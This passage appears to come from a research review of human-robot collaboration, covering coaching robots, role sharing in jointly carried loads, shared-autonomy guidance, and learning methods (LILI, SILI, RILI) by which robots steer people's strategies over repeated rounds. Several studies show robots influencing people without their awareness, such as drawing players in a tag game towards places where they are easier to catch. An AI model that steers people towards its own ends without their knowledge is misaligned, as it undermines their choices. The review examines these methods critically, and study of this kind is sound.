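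In *Socratic*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) then tried the coach on people. In one task, a person and a robot move three heavy boxes to a truck. They have to lift each box together, but each can see only part of the room and they can't talk. If they head for different boxes, one of them has to wait. The coach can see everything. When it estimates that advice would save the team more than six time steps, it pauses the game and suggests which box to go for. The person has to click to continue but can ignore the advice.

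Thirty people had the coach and thirty did not. The score was 150 minus the number of steps taken, and the researchers deducted one more point for each interruption. Coached teams averaged 90.8 points with 3.9 interruptions per game, while the others averaged 78.6 points. The deduction treats stopping to read a message and rethink a plan as equivalent to one extra step. That is a guess, but the deduction would have to be about four points per interruption to cancel the coached teams' gain.

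In a second task, where teams had 30 steps to rescue up to seven flood victims, coached teams saved 6.1 on average and uncoached teams saved 5.3. For this task, Seo and colleagues set the penalty for interruptions to zero because they considered a small delay justified if it helps the rescue. People rated the coach 3.81 out of 5 in the first task and 3.28 in the second. One person complained that a late suggestion had wasted a few moves.

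These are clear improvements in joint performance, which the table study never measured. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from choosing the right moment. The coach could see where both teammates were and the person often couldn't, so a map showing both of them might have helped as much, but the experiment didn't test this.

### A robot that asks for help

Sometimes the best thing a robot can suggest is that the person do the next step. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation*, built MICoBot, a household robot that uses a language model to negotiate who does what. For each step, it compares its own expected time, including the risk of failure, with

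(person's time × weight on human effort) / probability that the person agrees.

Suppose a step would take the robot 50 seconds and the person 10, and the designers count human time three times as heavily, so the person's 10 seconds count as 30. The robot divides that by the chance that the person will agree. At 50 percent, asking counts as 60 seconds, so the robot does the step itself. At 75 percent, asking counts as 40, so it asks. The robot estimates this chance from the tone of the conversation so far, which makes it roughly comparable to compliance.

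Eighteen people each worked on one of three tasks, such as assembling a toy car or packing a gift, once with MICoBot and once with a robot that left the division of work to a language model. Teams finished 78 percent of the tasks with MICoBot and 28 percent with the other robot. People also did more of the steps with MICoBot, 40 percent compared with 18 percent. The robot could not do some steps, such as using the drill, but the language model often assigned them to it anyway. Much of the difference therefore comes from MICoBot having learned in simulation which steps it could not do, not from it being more persuasive.

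Some evidence suggests that MICoBot also persuaded people. With discussion, the share of its requests that people accepted rose from 55 to 86 percent, compared with a rise from 70 to 75 percent for the other system. In one exchange, a person told the robot to cut open a package itself. The robot explained that it couldn't but offered to fetch the scissors, and the person agreed to do the cutting. Like the remark about the camera, the explanation gave the person a specific reason to change their mind. But MICoBot could also fail to respond to what people wanted. When someone wanted to straighten the tissue paper in a gift box, it kept asking for help with the lid and ribbons.

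### Signals that people miss or misread

In an emergency, even a short sentence can be too slow. Tanjim, St. George and colleagues (2025), in *Help or Hindrance*, studied a robotic crash cart, which holds supplies for reviving a patient. In a pilot study, the cart said "Kindly open drawer 1", and people were rummaging through the drawers before it finished. For the main study, the researchers shortened this to "Drawer 1".

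In that study, 84 participants practised on a dummy in teams of three or four while a hidden operator controlled the cart. The teams reported the lowest workload when the cart used speech to help them find supplies and flashing lights to remind them to give medication. Swapping the two signals was less helpful but still better than a silent cart. Tanjim and colleagues point out that a team can miss the lights if nobody is near the cart, while speech reaches everyone but adds to the noise of an emergency room. They measured only participants' opinions of the cart and ratings of their own workload, not how fast the teams treated the patient.

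A robot can also signal through its own movement, without a separate step for talking. In *Visual Proactivity* (Bo, Bejarano and colleagues, 2026), 30 people carried an object to a robot, which could meet them at any of four places. The robot predicted where the person was going. If another meeting place was closer to the robot, it drove towards a point between the two, nearer the one it preferred. If the person kept going the other way, it could slow down and ask them to choose.

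In 54 percent of the trials that Bo and colleagues analyzed, the person changed course without the robot speaking, which is close to the 60 percent of people who gave in to silent pushing in the table task. In another 30 percent the robot went to the person's choice, and in 16 percent it had to ask. People rated this robot higher for proposing good solutions and contributing to the team's fluency than the other two versions, which only followed them or predicted their path. But its movement was ambiguous at first, and one person thought it was going to the wrong place before realizing that it was guiding them.

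Like the table planner, this robot first tries to steer people silently and speaks only if they don't respond. That is sensible when misreading a movement does little harm, but trials with the steering robot took an average of 8.3 seconds longer, partly because it sometimes slowed down to ask. People didn't mind, but for a quick handover, the robot would have done better to go where they were already heading.

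## Who leads when a person and a robot move an object together

People turned a table with HERB by clicking buttons, but in *The role of roles*, Mörtl, Lawitzky and colleagues (2012) had 18 people push a real 44 kg table while a human-sized mobile robot held the other end. When two partners hold the same object, each can feel which way the other is pushing, so the force that moves the object also carries information. The partners also have to settle how much each of them pushes.

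### Splitting one push between two partners

The table stood on ball casters, so it was free to slide along the line between the two partners, slide across that line, or rotate. Each partner could push along the line or across it, which gives four forces to control three kinds of movement. The desired movement across the line and the desired rotation together determine exactly how hard each partner must push across it. Along the line, only the total force matters, so the partners can split it however they like.

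In this experiment, a role is a rule for splitting that total. If the table needs a force *F* along the line, and *s* is a number between −1 and 1 that sets the robot's effort, then

robot's force = *F*(1 + *s*) / 2 and person's force = *F*(1 − *s*) / 2.

To speed the table up by half a metre per second every second, the pair needs 44 × 0.5 = 22 newtons of force, plus 14 newtons to overcome friction, for a total of 36 newtons.

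| *s* | Robot's force | Person's force |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 N | 36 N |
| 0 | 18 N | 18 N |
| 0.5 | 27 N | 9 N |
| 1 | 36 N | 0 N |

The table moves the same way in every row. Beyond this range, the partners would work against each other. At *s* = 1.5, the robot would push with 45 newtons and the person would have to hold back with 9, and those opposing 9 newtons would only squeeze or stretch the table.

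The robot controls only its own share of the force, so if the person pushes harder than the formula assumes, the table moves faster than planned. Leading therefore means something narrower here than it did for HERB. Both partners already know the route, and the leader supplies most of the force and so largely sets the pace.

### Three rules for the robot's share

Mörtl and colleagues compared three rules. Under the constant rule, *s* stays at 0. A person who pushes as hard as the robot in the same direction moves the table at the speed the robot planned, and a person who pushes equally hard in the opposite direction cancels the robot's force.

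Under the force-weighted rule, *s* starts at −1 and rises while the person pushes in the expected direction. It also rises if the person does nothing, because the robot treats not pushing as agreement. If the person pushes the other way, *s* falls. The harder the person pushes, the faster *s* changes. With the settings in the experiment, a person who does nothing hands over the whole load in ten seconds, and one who pushes steadily with 20 newtons in the expected direction hands it over in five. An opposing push of 20 newtons takes the robot from full effort back to minimum in two and a half seconds.

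The three-step rule responds only to whether the person is pushing with the robot or against it, not how hard. The robot moves between three levels of effort, −1, 0 and 1. It climbs from the lowest to the highest after the person has pushed with it for roughly ten seconds, but a second or two of opposition brings it back down. Mörtl and colleagues included this version to see whether people would find a few distinct roles easier to understand than a gradual change.

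Under both of the changing rules, the robot takes over unless the person objects.

### The fastest robot and the most trusted one

Each participant moved the table with the robot to four marked positions and back to the start, around obstacles in a room about eight metres square. They did this three times with each rule, using one hand and without talking.

People finished significantly faster with the force-weighted rule than with either of the others, and they also did the least physical work. The three-step rule produced the least pushing in opposite directions, but people did the most work with it and were not significantly faster than with the constant rule. Mörtl and colleagues suggest that people could see what the robot was doing under the three-step rule, so they had less need to push back and forth to find out. The researchers also saw participants speed up and slow down as they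 adjusted to the robot's jumps in effort, which may explain the extra time.

The force-weighted robot spent most of its time close to full effort, while the constant robot always worked at half effort. This makes it hard to tell how much of the gain came from adjusting the role and how much from the robot doing more. A robot that always worked at full effort might have been just as fast, but the experiment didn't include one. Such a robot would be harder to stop, which is a good reason to let the person's force reduce its effort.

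Mörtl and colleagues' study gives much stronger evidence that people disliked abrupt role changes than that they disliked gradual ones. The significant differences the researchers list in the ratings all involve the three-step robot, which people found less comfortable than either of the others and less predictable than the constant one. The researchers conclude that people preferred the constant role even though the force-weighted one performed better. On average, people did rate the constant robot as the most collaborative, and they were most confident that it would do the task correctly. But the researchers list no significant difference in ratings between these two robots, and people tended to find the task less demanding with the force-weighted one. The questionnaire also didn't ask which robot people would choose.

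People usually didn't consciously notice the gradual changes. But they felt more time pressure with the force-weighted robot, and Mörtl and colleagues think this may be why they finished sooner. If so, the robot changed its partners' behaviour as well as taking work off them.

Feeling in control was a poor guide to performance. People felt significantly more in control with the three-step robot than with the force-weighted one, possibly because they couldn't predict the three-step robot and pushed harder to compensate. Mörtl and colleagues still recommend something like the three-step rule for training, since learners who don't notice that a machine is guiding them tend to go along with it and don't learn the task. They suggest the force-weighted rule for working quickly with little effort, and the constant rule for children and elderly people, for whom comfort and trust may matter most.

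### When the partners have different routes in mind

The obstacles in this experiment left only one sensible route, so nobody had to decide where the table should go. Evrard and Kheddar (2009), in *Homotopy switching model for dyad haptic interaction in physical collaborative tasks*, had earlier proposed a model for partners who each have their own route in mind. At the time, designers usually fixed the roles in advance and made the person the leader. Evrard and Kheddar point out that a robot that only follows can reach a position where its arm can't move any further. The robot would do better to take the lead before that happens.

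Their model gives each partner two ways of acting. *L* is what the partner would do as a leader, which is to move the object along their own planned route. *F* is what they would do as a follower, which is to move with the force they feel. What the partner actually does is a mixture of the two,

*u* = *aL* + (1 − *a*)*F*,

where *a* can take any value from 0 (pure following) to 1 (pure leading). Suppose that as a leader the robot would raise the object at 10 centimetres per second, and as a follower it would lower it at 2. With *a* at 0.75, it raises the object at 7 centimetres per second, and with *a* at 0.25, at only 1. "Homotopy" is the mathematical term for this kind of continuous change from one function into another.

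Each partner has a separate *a*, and the two don't have to add up to 1. If both are 0, each partner waits for the other, and a heavy object sinks to the floor. If both are 1 and the partners' routes differ, the stronger partner wins or the object gets stuck. Evrard and Kheddar wanted *a* to change gradually so that the person has time to notice and respond. A robot that can only switch abruptly would have to flip between roles whenever the partners were still negotiating.

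In an informal test of the model, one person used a force-feedback device to help a simulated humanoid robot lift an object over an obstacle. The robot changed roles at preset times, whatever the person did. In some trials it led throughout, but the person never felt that it was leading. He didn't trust it to clear the obstacle, so he kept applying a "safety" force. The robot's planned route passed much closer to the obstacle than the one he chose when he led. The role changes also confused him at first.

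A trial with one person can't show how people generally react, but it illustrates that setting a robot to lead doesn't make the person follow. Evrard and Kheddar suspect that their leading controller was too soft to resist the participant's pushing, which would have left him with real control over the object. According to Mörtl and colleagues, Kheddar later warned that blending a stable leading controller with a stable following one doesn't guarantee a stable result.

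### Estimating how hard the person will push

Evrard and Kheddar left open how a robot should choose *a* during a task. One approach treats the pair as players in a game. Li, Tee and colleagues (2015) used this idea in *Continuous role adaptation for human-robot shared control* to build a robot that adjusts its role to whether the person seems to want to lead or follow, which it estimates from the force between them.

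In *Differential game theory for versatile physical human–robot interaction*, Li, Carboni and colleagues (2019) had the robot estimate the person's whole control strategy, meaning how they turn an error into a push. Drnach and Ting (2019) explain the method in a commentary, *Ask this robot for a helping hand*. The person holds a handle on the robot and moves it to a target. The robot predicts how the handle will move, and if the actual movement differs, it corrects its estimate of the person's strategy.

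In a simplified example, the target is 10 centimetres away and the robot estimates that the person will push with 1 newton per centimetre of distance, or 10 newtons. If the handle moves as though the person were pushing with only 6 newtons, the robot lowers its estimate to 0.6 newtons per centimetre. If the movement needs 10 newtons, the robot adds the other 4. This robot estimates how strongly a person acts on their current plan, whereas HERB estimated how likely they were to change it.

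The robot can use the estimate to make the task harder as well as easier. Depending on how the designers weight errors, it can give all the help a person needs, give slightly less so that they don't slack off, or push the handle away from the target. In experiments with healthy people, the robot helped those who were too weak to complete the movement, and it shifted automatically from helping to opposing them as they improved. Drnach and Ting compare such a robot to a personal trainer. Opposing a person makes the current movement worse but is meant to improve later ones, so the robot should be judged by how well the person does afterwards without it rather than by joint performance in the moment.

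In *Human–Robot Role Arbitration via Differential Game Theory*, Franceschi, Pedrocchi and Beschi use two kinds of game to decide who leads. The partners pursue a common objective in a cooperative game and their own objectives in a non-cooperative one. The robot's objective includes the person's goal only in the cooperative game, so the choice of game affects what the robot does when it and the person disagree.

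Vianello, Ivaldi and colleagues (2023) wrote in *The effects of role transitions and adaptation in human–cobot collaboration* that little was still known about how people perceive and react to a robot that changes its role or planned path.

### Resistance as a message to the operator

Like Evrard and Kheddar's participant, someone who controls a robot arm from a distance often can't tell what the robot is trying to do. In ordinary shared autonomy, the robot guesses the operator's goal and blends its own command with theirs, much as Evrard and Kheddar blended leading and following. The operator sees only the result. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, added a force that makes the arm respond more readily in some directions than in others.

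When the robot isn't confident about the operator's goal, it only adds resistance. The strength of this resistance is

2 − *d* × cos(angle),

where the angle is between the direction the operator chooses and the one the robot has inferred, and *d* grows with the robot's confidence. At half the confidence needed to start guiding actively, *d* is 1. The resistance is then 1 in the robot's direction, 2 at right angles to it and 3 in the opposite direction. With the settings in the experiment, an arm moving at 10 centimetres per second would meet about 1, 2 or 3 newtons of drag. Even an operator with an ordinary game controller, which can't transmit this force to the hand, can see the arm become sluggish.

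Once the robot is confident enough, it stops resisting and starts pulling the arm towards the goal. A similar force steers the operator away from positions where the arm would lose the ability to move in some directions, a danger the operator may not be able to see.

Twelve people, nine of them with a background in robotics, used the arm to pick up stationery from a desk. They used it without assistance, with ordinary shared autonomy and with the added guidance. In some trials they kept one goal, while in others they changed goals once or repeatedly when they heard a sound. The guided version was significantly faster than the other two. It also produced significantly less disagreement, which Chen and colleagues measured by how much the person's and the robot's commands differed in direction. Ordinary shared autonomy did not noticeably reduce disagreement compared with no assistance, and it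 increased disagreement when people kept changing goals. Ten of the twelve preferred the guided version.

Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to better communication. That is plausible, because people rated the guided version higher for giving cues they could perceive and understand, and said they had adjusted to those cues. But the added force also moves the arm, so some of the time saved may have come from physical help that people didn't need to understand. Testing a version that showed the same information without pushing would separate the two effects. The steering here is milder than in the joystick study, where the robot tried to change which bottle people wanted. This robot tried to help people reach the item they had already chosen or been assigned, though it could pull them towards the wrong one if it guessed badly.

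### A robot that works around the person

Partners who assemble something from many pieces can work in parallel, so leading means deciding who moves which piece. The robot in *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning*, by Merlo, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2026), leaves this decision largely to the person. The person can pick up any piece at any time or tell the robot what to do, and the robot chooses its next move accordingly.

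For each remaining piece, the robot multiplies several numbers to get a score, then takes the piece with the lowest score above zero. A zero rules the piece out, for example because another piece has to be placed first. Pieces further from the person's hand score lower, so the robot tends to leave the nearby ones to the person. A language model, GPT-5.1, turns spoken requests into another factor, which is 0.01 for pieces the person wants the robot to place, 100 for pieces the person wants to place, and 1 for the rest. If a distant piece scores 0.4 and a nearby one scores 1, the robot normally takes the distant piece. But if the person asks it to place the nearby one, that piece's score drops to 0.01 and the robot takes it instead.

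The robot also needs to detect what the person is doing. A camera tracks the hand and the pieces, and the system calculates how much information the movement of one gives about the movement of the other. If the hand is close to a piece and the two move together, the person is probably holding it. The system then uses entropy, a measure of unpredictability, to detect when the piece settles into position. If the position is wrong, the cost factor for that piece drops to 0.001, and the robot moves it to the correct position without asking. This is the only point at which the robot overrules the person.

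Merlo and colleagues tested the complete system with one expert and seven puzzle pieces. In the main experiment, 14 people assembled two figures from 14 pieces. Tracking that many pieces was too slow, so the experimenter recorded by hand which ones people had placed. The results therefore support the way of dividing the work, but provide little evidence about the entropy-based monitoring.

Each person worked once with this robot and once with a system that assigned pieces to both partners. People finished significantly faster, waited less and felt less frustrated when they were free to choose. They also found it clearer how the robot chose its actions, and nearly everyone felt less forced. Twelve preferred this version and one had no preference. The remaining person preferred being assigned pieces because the robot seemed to be following a strategy and they trusted it, even without knowing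 what the strategy was.

Part of the time saving came from people doing more of the work. With assigned pieces, each partner always placed seven, so the pair could not finish until the robot had placed its seven. When people could choose, they placed 8.7 on average and left the slower robot with 5.3. They did not report a significantly higher workload, but the puzzle pieces were light. With the 44 kg table, people finished fastest when the robot did most of the pushing.

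## Repeated games in which a robot learns and shifts its partner's strategy

The table and puzzle robots adjusted to a person during a single task. When a robot meets the same partner many times, the partner may also change plans between meetings because of what the robot did last time. It can then be worth accepting a slightly lower reward now to get a more useful partner in the next round. HERB could plan ahead this way because its designers had listed the two ways of turning the table. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers at Stanford and Virginia Tech developed a series of methods that need no such list, because the robot works out its partner's hidden strategy from its own experience of earlier rounds.

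### Air hockey against a robot that changes its aim

In *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020), one robot arm shoots pucks at another. The striker aims left, middle or right, and picks a new direction after each round based on which side of the puck the blocking robot ended on. The blocker earns 1 point for stopping a shot and another if the shot was on the left, and loses some reward for being far from the puck. It can see its own position and how far the puck has travelled towards it, but not the puck's side-to-side position, so it has to predict the shot.

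Their method is called LILI, for Learning and Influencing Latent Intent. It assumes that the partner sticks to one strategy within a round and changes only between rounds. The robot trains three neural networks together:

- The encoder takes the record of the last round (the robot's positions, moves and rewards) and turns it into eight numbers. This short code, *z*, represents the strategy the partner will use in the next round.
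- The decoder takes the code, along with the robot's positions and moves in that next round, and predicts what happens at each step and how much reward the robot gets.
- The policy chooses the robot's moves, given the current situation and the code.

Nobody tells the robot what the striker's strategy was, so it can't check the code directly. Instead, training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make what actually happened as probable as possible, by maximising

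the sum, over all rounds *i* and steps *t*, of log *P*(next position, reward | position, move, record of round *i* − 1).

The record of the previous round can affect the prediction only through the code. If the code holds no information about where the next shot will go, the decoder will keep predicting the wrong rewards.

The policy maximises the expected value of

*R*₁ + γ*R*₂ + γ²*R*₃ + …,

where *R*₁ is the reward from the current round, *R*₂ the reward from the next, and so on. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rounds count. The formula contains no bonus for influencing anyone. The robot learns to steer only because its moves in one round affect the partner's strategy, and therefore its own reward, in the next.

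### Two rounds of hockey

The striker follows this rule:

| Shot this round | Next shot if the blocker ends to the right of the puck | Next shot if the blocker ends to the left of the puck |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Middle | Right |
| Middle | Left | Right |
| Right | Middle | Left |

Suppose the striker shoots down the middle and the blocker has predicted this. The blocker can stop the puck with either side of its paddle, and earns about 1 point both ways. If it stands slightly to the right of the puck, the next shot goes left, and stopping that shot is worth 2 points. If it stands slightly to the left, the next shot goes right, and stopping it is worth 1. With γ at 0.9, standing to the right is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 over the two rounds, compared with 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 for standing to the left. A robot that considers only the current round has no reason to prefer either side.

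After the left shot, the blocker can stand to the right again to send the striker back to the middle, and then repeat the cycle. The blocker can draw a left shot at most every other round, because the striker never aims the same way twice in a row.

In the last 100 rounds of training, LILI stopped 91 percent of shots. A standard learning method with no model of its partner stopped 44 percent, mostly by guarding one half of the table, and random movement stopped 18 percent. To measure what steering added, Xie and colleagues also trained a version of LILI that predicts the striker but maximises only the current round's reward. The striker aimed in all three directions equally often against that version, but sent 41 percent of shots left against full LILI, about halfway between an even split and the maximum of 50 percent. Full LILI earned an average reward of 1.15 per round, compared with 1.0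 for the version without steering. Most of LILI's success therefore seems to come from predicting the striker, with steering adding a modest amount.

Steering helps only if some of the partner's strategies suit the robot better than others. After each round of a simulated chase, a hidden target moves a short way around a circle, clockwise if the robot ended the round inside the circle and anticlockwise if it ended outside. The version that only predicts reached the target every time, but followed it wherever it went. Full LILI deliberately stopped short or overshot, which kept the target close to the robot's starting point. In a moon-landing game and two driving simulations, all the partner's strategies were equally good for the robot, and the two versions performed the same.

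### A reward for keeping the partner steady

A partner who keeps switching strategies is hard to predict, so a robot might do better by getting its partner to settle on one. Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, give the example of two volleyball teammates who both hesitate when the ball comes down between them. If one always steps back, the other learns to take the ball.

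Their method, SILI (Stable Influencing of Latent Intent), builds on LILI but changes the reward to

total reward = (1 − β) × task reward + β × stability reward.

In most of their tasks, the code sorts the partner's strategies into categories. The stability reward is then −1 if the predicted strategy changes and 0 if it doesn't. Avoiding a change is therefore worth β / (1 − β) points of task reward. That is 1 point when β is 0.5, the value in the main experiments, and 4 points when β is 0.8. When Wang and colleagues varied β in one of the tasks, the robot did best between 0.4 and 0.8. It didn't learn to keep the partner steady at lower values and neglected the task at higher ones.

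Wang and colleagues tested SILI in seven simulated tasks, all with scripted partners. In one, a fast car repeatedly has to pass a slower one on a three-lane road. If the fast car moves into the left lane early enough, the slower car keeps to the right next time. Otherwise, the slower car tries to cut it off. Of the methods compared, including LILI and the standard learner, only SILI learned to avoid every collision.

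Another task shows why a separate reward for stability can help. A speaker uses signals to tell the robot which of three places to go to, and the robot has to learn what the signals mean. The meanings may change unless the robot passes close to the speaker. SILI learned to make this detour after about 250 rounds. LILI learned it only after about 1,250 rounds, then stopped making it because its task reward had fallen. The detour lowers that reward at first and raises it only once the robot has learned what the signals mean.

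Wang and colleagues point out that some partners can't be stabilised, such as the hockey striker, whose rule forces it to change direction every time. They also say that stabilising does no harm in the long run if the partner can settle on a strategy at least as good for the robot as any other. In most of their tasks all the strategies were equally good, but with human teammates they often aren't. If someone has settled on the worse of two plans, the stability reward rewards the robot for leaving them there, and the task reward has to be large enough to outweigh it.

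### Partners who follow different rules

LILI and SILI assume that every partner reacts to the robot by the same fixed rule. People don't all follow the same rule, and the last round alone may not reveal which one a partner is following. Suppose the robot ends a round of the chase outside the circle and the target then moves clockwise. The target may move clockwise only when the robot ends outside, or it may do so after every round. The robot can tell these rules apart only after it has also ended a round inside the circle.

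In *RILI* (Robustly Influencing Latent Intent), Parekh, Habibian and Losey (2022) therefore gave the encoder the last four rounds as input. They trained the robot on three simulated tasks (a chase, driving and reaching for objects), each with three scripted partners. After every round there was a 1 percent chance that the partner would change, and the robot was not told when this happened. RILI performed better on average than LILI, SILI and the standard learner.

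A later version, described in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (Parekh and Losey, 2022), uses one code for the partner's current strategy and another for the rule by which the partner changes it. The robot infers the rule from the last four strategy codes, then combines both codes with the record of the last round to predict the next strategy. It also estimates how uncertain the prediction is, so the policy can act cautiously when it has little information.

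Parekh and Losey ran the chase for 30,000 rounds with about 300 scripted partners. By the end, RILI performed about as well as a robot that could see where its partner was hiding, while LILI and SILI did no better than a robot that just went to the centre of the circle. This tests prediction well but not steering, because each partner moved a fixed distance between rounds whatever the robot did. Another version of the chase gives better evidence of steering because it had four kinds of partner, two of which reacted to the robot. With one of these two, RILI alternated between ending inside and outside the circle to keep the partner nearby, as LILI had learned to do in 2020. LILI no longer managed this once it had to learn from all four kinds of partner.

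### What happened when people played

Xie and colleagues had planned for at least ten people to play hockey against LILI, but the pandemic restricted access to their lab, and a pilot test showed that the robot wasn't ready. It had learned to stop the puck with the edges of its paddle, and it often missed when people's shots were slightly off. This may result directly from the steering, since the robot influences the striker by standing to one side of the puck.

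They did test the version that only predicts against a person, an expert who aimed away from the robot's last position, as the robot striker had. It stopped 29 of 40 shots, compared with 18 of 40 for the standard learner. This shows that the predictions can carry over to a person, at least one who follows the expected rule, but the test did not cover steering.

Parekh, Habibian and Losey then tested RILI with 18 people. In each of 35 rounds, a robot arm pushed four coloured blocks different distances across a table, and the person stacked them into a tower. The robot had to find an arrangement that would lead the person to build a particular tower, but nobody told the participants which one. For instance, if someone puts the nearest block at the bottom, the robot should push the target tower's bottom block closest to them.

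Over the last five rounds, people working with RILI built towers significantly closer to the target than people working with SILI. SILI often left all four blocks at about the same distance, so people stacked them roughly at random, while RILI spread the blocks out. RILI also did better with people who built from the ends inwards, a rule neither robot was trained on.

The experiment shows that a robot can steer people through the placement of objects alone, but its design made steering fairly easy. The researchers worried that everyone would build from the bottom up, so they told participants which of three rules to follow. People therefore had no reason to prefer a different tower, and their only real choice was what to do when blocks were close together. The reported significance is probably also overstated, because the test seems to treat the 90 final towers as independent, although they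 came from only 18 people.

Parekh and Losey gave people more freedom in a game of tag. In each round, 22 participants chose where to hide on a circle on a screen, moving at most a quarter of the way around it, and the robot tried to reach them. It couldn't see where they were and learned only from its reward, which was higher the closer it got. It started with no experience of the game and kept what it had learned from one person to the next. Over 15,000 rounds, the robot caught people 37 percent more often with RILI than with LILI.

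The robot always began in the upper half of the circle, so it could catch people more easily there. Someone hiding at random would choose the upper half about 50 percent of the time. In the last 1,000 rounds, people hid there significantly more often with RILI than with LILI. This is the clearest evidence from these studies that RILI changes people's behavior over a series of rounds when they are free to choose their own strategies. However, each method had only one training run, so some of the difference may be luck. The game was also a contest, and the robot improved its score by drawing people to places where they were easier to catch.

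In the last experiment, 11 people each played a game with a robot arm. In every round, the person and the robot each chose one of five coloured blocks, and the robot tried to match the person's choice. The robot had practised for 10,000 rounds with simulated partners, some of which copied its last choice while others avoided or ignored it. Each participant played 30 rounds with RILI and 30 with LILI. For 10 of the 11 people, the robot matched more blocks with RILI than with LILI.

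LILI chose the middle block 87 percent of the time, although people working with it chose that block in only 34 percent of rounds. The middle is a safe choice for a robot that can't predict its partner, because it is never very far from the right answer. Two participants helped by copying the robot's previous choice, and both ended up on the middle block as well. LILI got its best results with these two, but they had adapted to the robot rather than the other way around.

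RILI's advantage here seems to come mainly from better prediction. The robot earned a bonus when people chose the block on their far right, which was the easiest for it to reach, so steering them there would have raised its reward. But people working with RILI chose one of the two end blocks 41 percent of the time, close to the 40 percent expected if they picked evenly among the five. Parekh and Losey don't give separate figures for the two ends, so people may still have shifted from the far left to the far right. The researchers had also asked participants to choose a pattern and stick to it, which left the robot little room to influence them.

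### Thousands of rounds of practice

People played the 30 rounds with each robot in less than 20 minutes. At 20 minutes per 30 rounds, a person would need about 110 hours to play the 10,000 practice rounds. Harder tasks need even more rounds. In a simulation where the robot had to choose three of eight blocks in the same order as its partner, RILI was still well short of the best possible performance after 50,000 rounds.

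Parekh and Losey suggest training with simulated partners first, as they did for the block-matching task. This saves people's time, but someone has to decide how the simulated partners behave. For the tower experiment, the researchers wrote four building rules they thought people would find intuitive.

The tower robot also saved time by retraining only part of its system for each new person. Pushing a block across a table works the same way with any partner, so Parekh, Habibian and Losey froze the policy and updated only the encoder and decoder. The robot kept between 10 and 80 sequences of moves from its training. In each round, it used the decoder to predict how much reward each sequence would earn with the current partner, then carried out the one with the highest prediction. In simulations with an unfamiliar partner, this method was much faster than training from scratch.

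The shortcut has two drawbacks. The robot can only repeat moves that it learned with earlier partners, so it may fail if a new partner needs different ones. It also chooses the sequence it predicts will earn the most reward in the coming round, which gives up the planning across rounds that led LILI to steer its partner. Losing that planning mattered little with the towers, because the robot placed the blocks just before the person built.

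### Partners unlike those in training

Parekh and Losey tested RILI on unfamiliar behaviour by asking people online how they would avoid the robot in the chase and turning the answers into four new scripted partners. One always moved to the point opposite the robot's last position. RILI's performance dropped at first, but over 1,000 further rounds it recovered almost to the level of a robot that could see its partner. LILI and SILI recovered only to about the level of the standard learner. A similar drop may explain why RILI did worse than LILI with one person in the block-matching task. He used a familiar pattern with LILI but an unfamiliar one with RILI, and 30 rounds left little time to recover.

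Parekh and Losey also give a mathematical guarantee for new partners. If the robot's cost in each round is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, then with probability 1 − δ,

average cost with all partners ≤ average cost with partners met so far + √[(*K* + ln(2√*N* / δ)) / 2*N*].

*N* is the number of partners the robot has met, counting each different way of reacting as a partner, and *K* measures how far the robot's estimates have moved from their starting point. Even if *K* is 0, a guarantee with 95 percent confidence allows the cost to be up to 0.26 higher after 40 partners and 0.06 higher after 1,000. In simulations with 10 to 40 partners, the actual cost stayed within the limit. But the guarantee is loose when *N* is small, and it holds only if new partners come from the same population as the old ones, so designers can't use it to predict how a robot trained with scripted partners will do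 with people.

RILI also has difficulty with a partner who changes rules often, because it infers the rule from four rounds and assumes the partner followed the same one throughout. This assumption is correct about 97 percent of the time if the rule has a 1 percent chance of changing after each round, but only about half the time if the chance is 20 percent. In simulations, RILI did worse at the 20 percent rate, though still better than the other methods.

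In those simulations, partners changed their rules at random. Real people may change because of the robot, for example by learning to resist it. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, argue that methods like LILI and RILI leave out this possibility. They also say that such robots never act just to learn about a partner, because they plan as if their uncertainty will soon disappear. By contrast, HERB's planner could have the robot disagree with someone early on to learn how adaptable they were.

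Sagheb and colleagues built a planner that accounts for how its actions will affect both the partner's next strategy and the rule that produces it. They compared it with a RILI-type method in three tasks, each with 50 simulated people who played 100 rounds apiece. The planner influenced them significantly more often in all three tasks. When the simulated people changed their rules, the RILI-type robot had to relearn how they behaved.

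In 2026, Mun and colleagues used a similar approach for their merging car. The car tracks how much the driver currently cares about making progress and avoiding a collision and, separately, the driver's slower-changing belief about whether the car will yield. The designers specified how this belief affects driving, so the car doesn't need thousands of practice rounds to learn it. But the car's plans rely on each driver reacting roughly as the designers assumed.

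## A cooking game where an agent learns to steer from recordings of people

LILI and RILI needed thousands of rounds of practice, so their designers trained them mostly with simulated partners. Hong and colleagues wanted an agent that could steer people without practising on anyone, real or simulated. They trained it on a few dozen recordings of two people playing *Overcooked* together.

They also wanted to drop two assumptions of earlier research. Much of the work on influence comes from competitive games, where an agent can assume its opponent plays close to optimally. That assumption makes little sense when the agent is steering someone because they play below their best. LILI also relies on a partner keeping the same strategy for a whole round, but a cook can change plans within a round, from one onion to the next.

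### The kitchens and the recordings

The research version of *Overcooked* takes place in a small kitchen made of square tiles. The players put three ingredients in a pot, let the soup cook, put it on a plate and deliver it, which earns the team 20 points. At each step a player can stand still, move in one of four directions, or interact with whatever is in front of them.

Hong and colleagues ran two experiments, each with two kitchens. The first used Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination. In Asymmetric Advantages, each player has a separate side and is closer to some things than others. In Forced Coordination, neither player can reach everything, so they have to pass items across a counter. The second experiment used Open Asymmetric Advantages and Counter Circuit, where the players share the floor and can block each other.

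The rules are simple enough that people usually choose a good plan, which leaves an agent little to improve. The researchers therefore created suboptimal play by changing the reward without telling the human partner. In one version of Asymmetric Advantages, the team earned more if the human delivered the soup. In other tasks, it earned more for soups made only of tomatoes. When such a soup is worth double, a person who adds a single onion unknowingly reduces its value from 40 points to 20.

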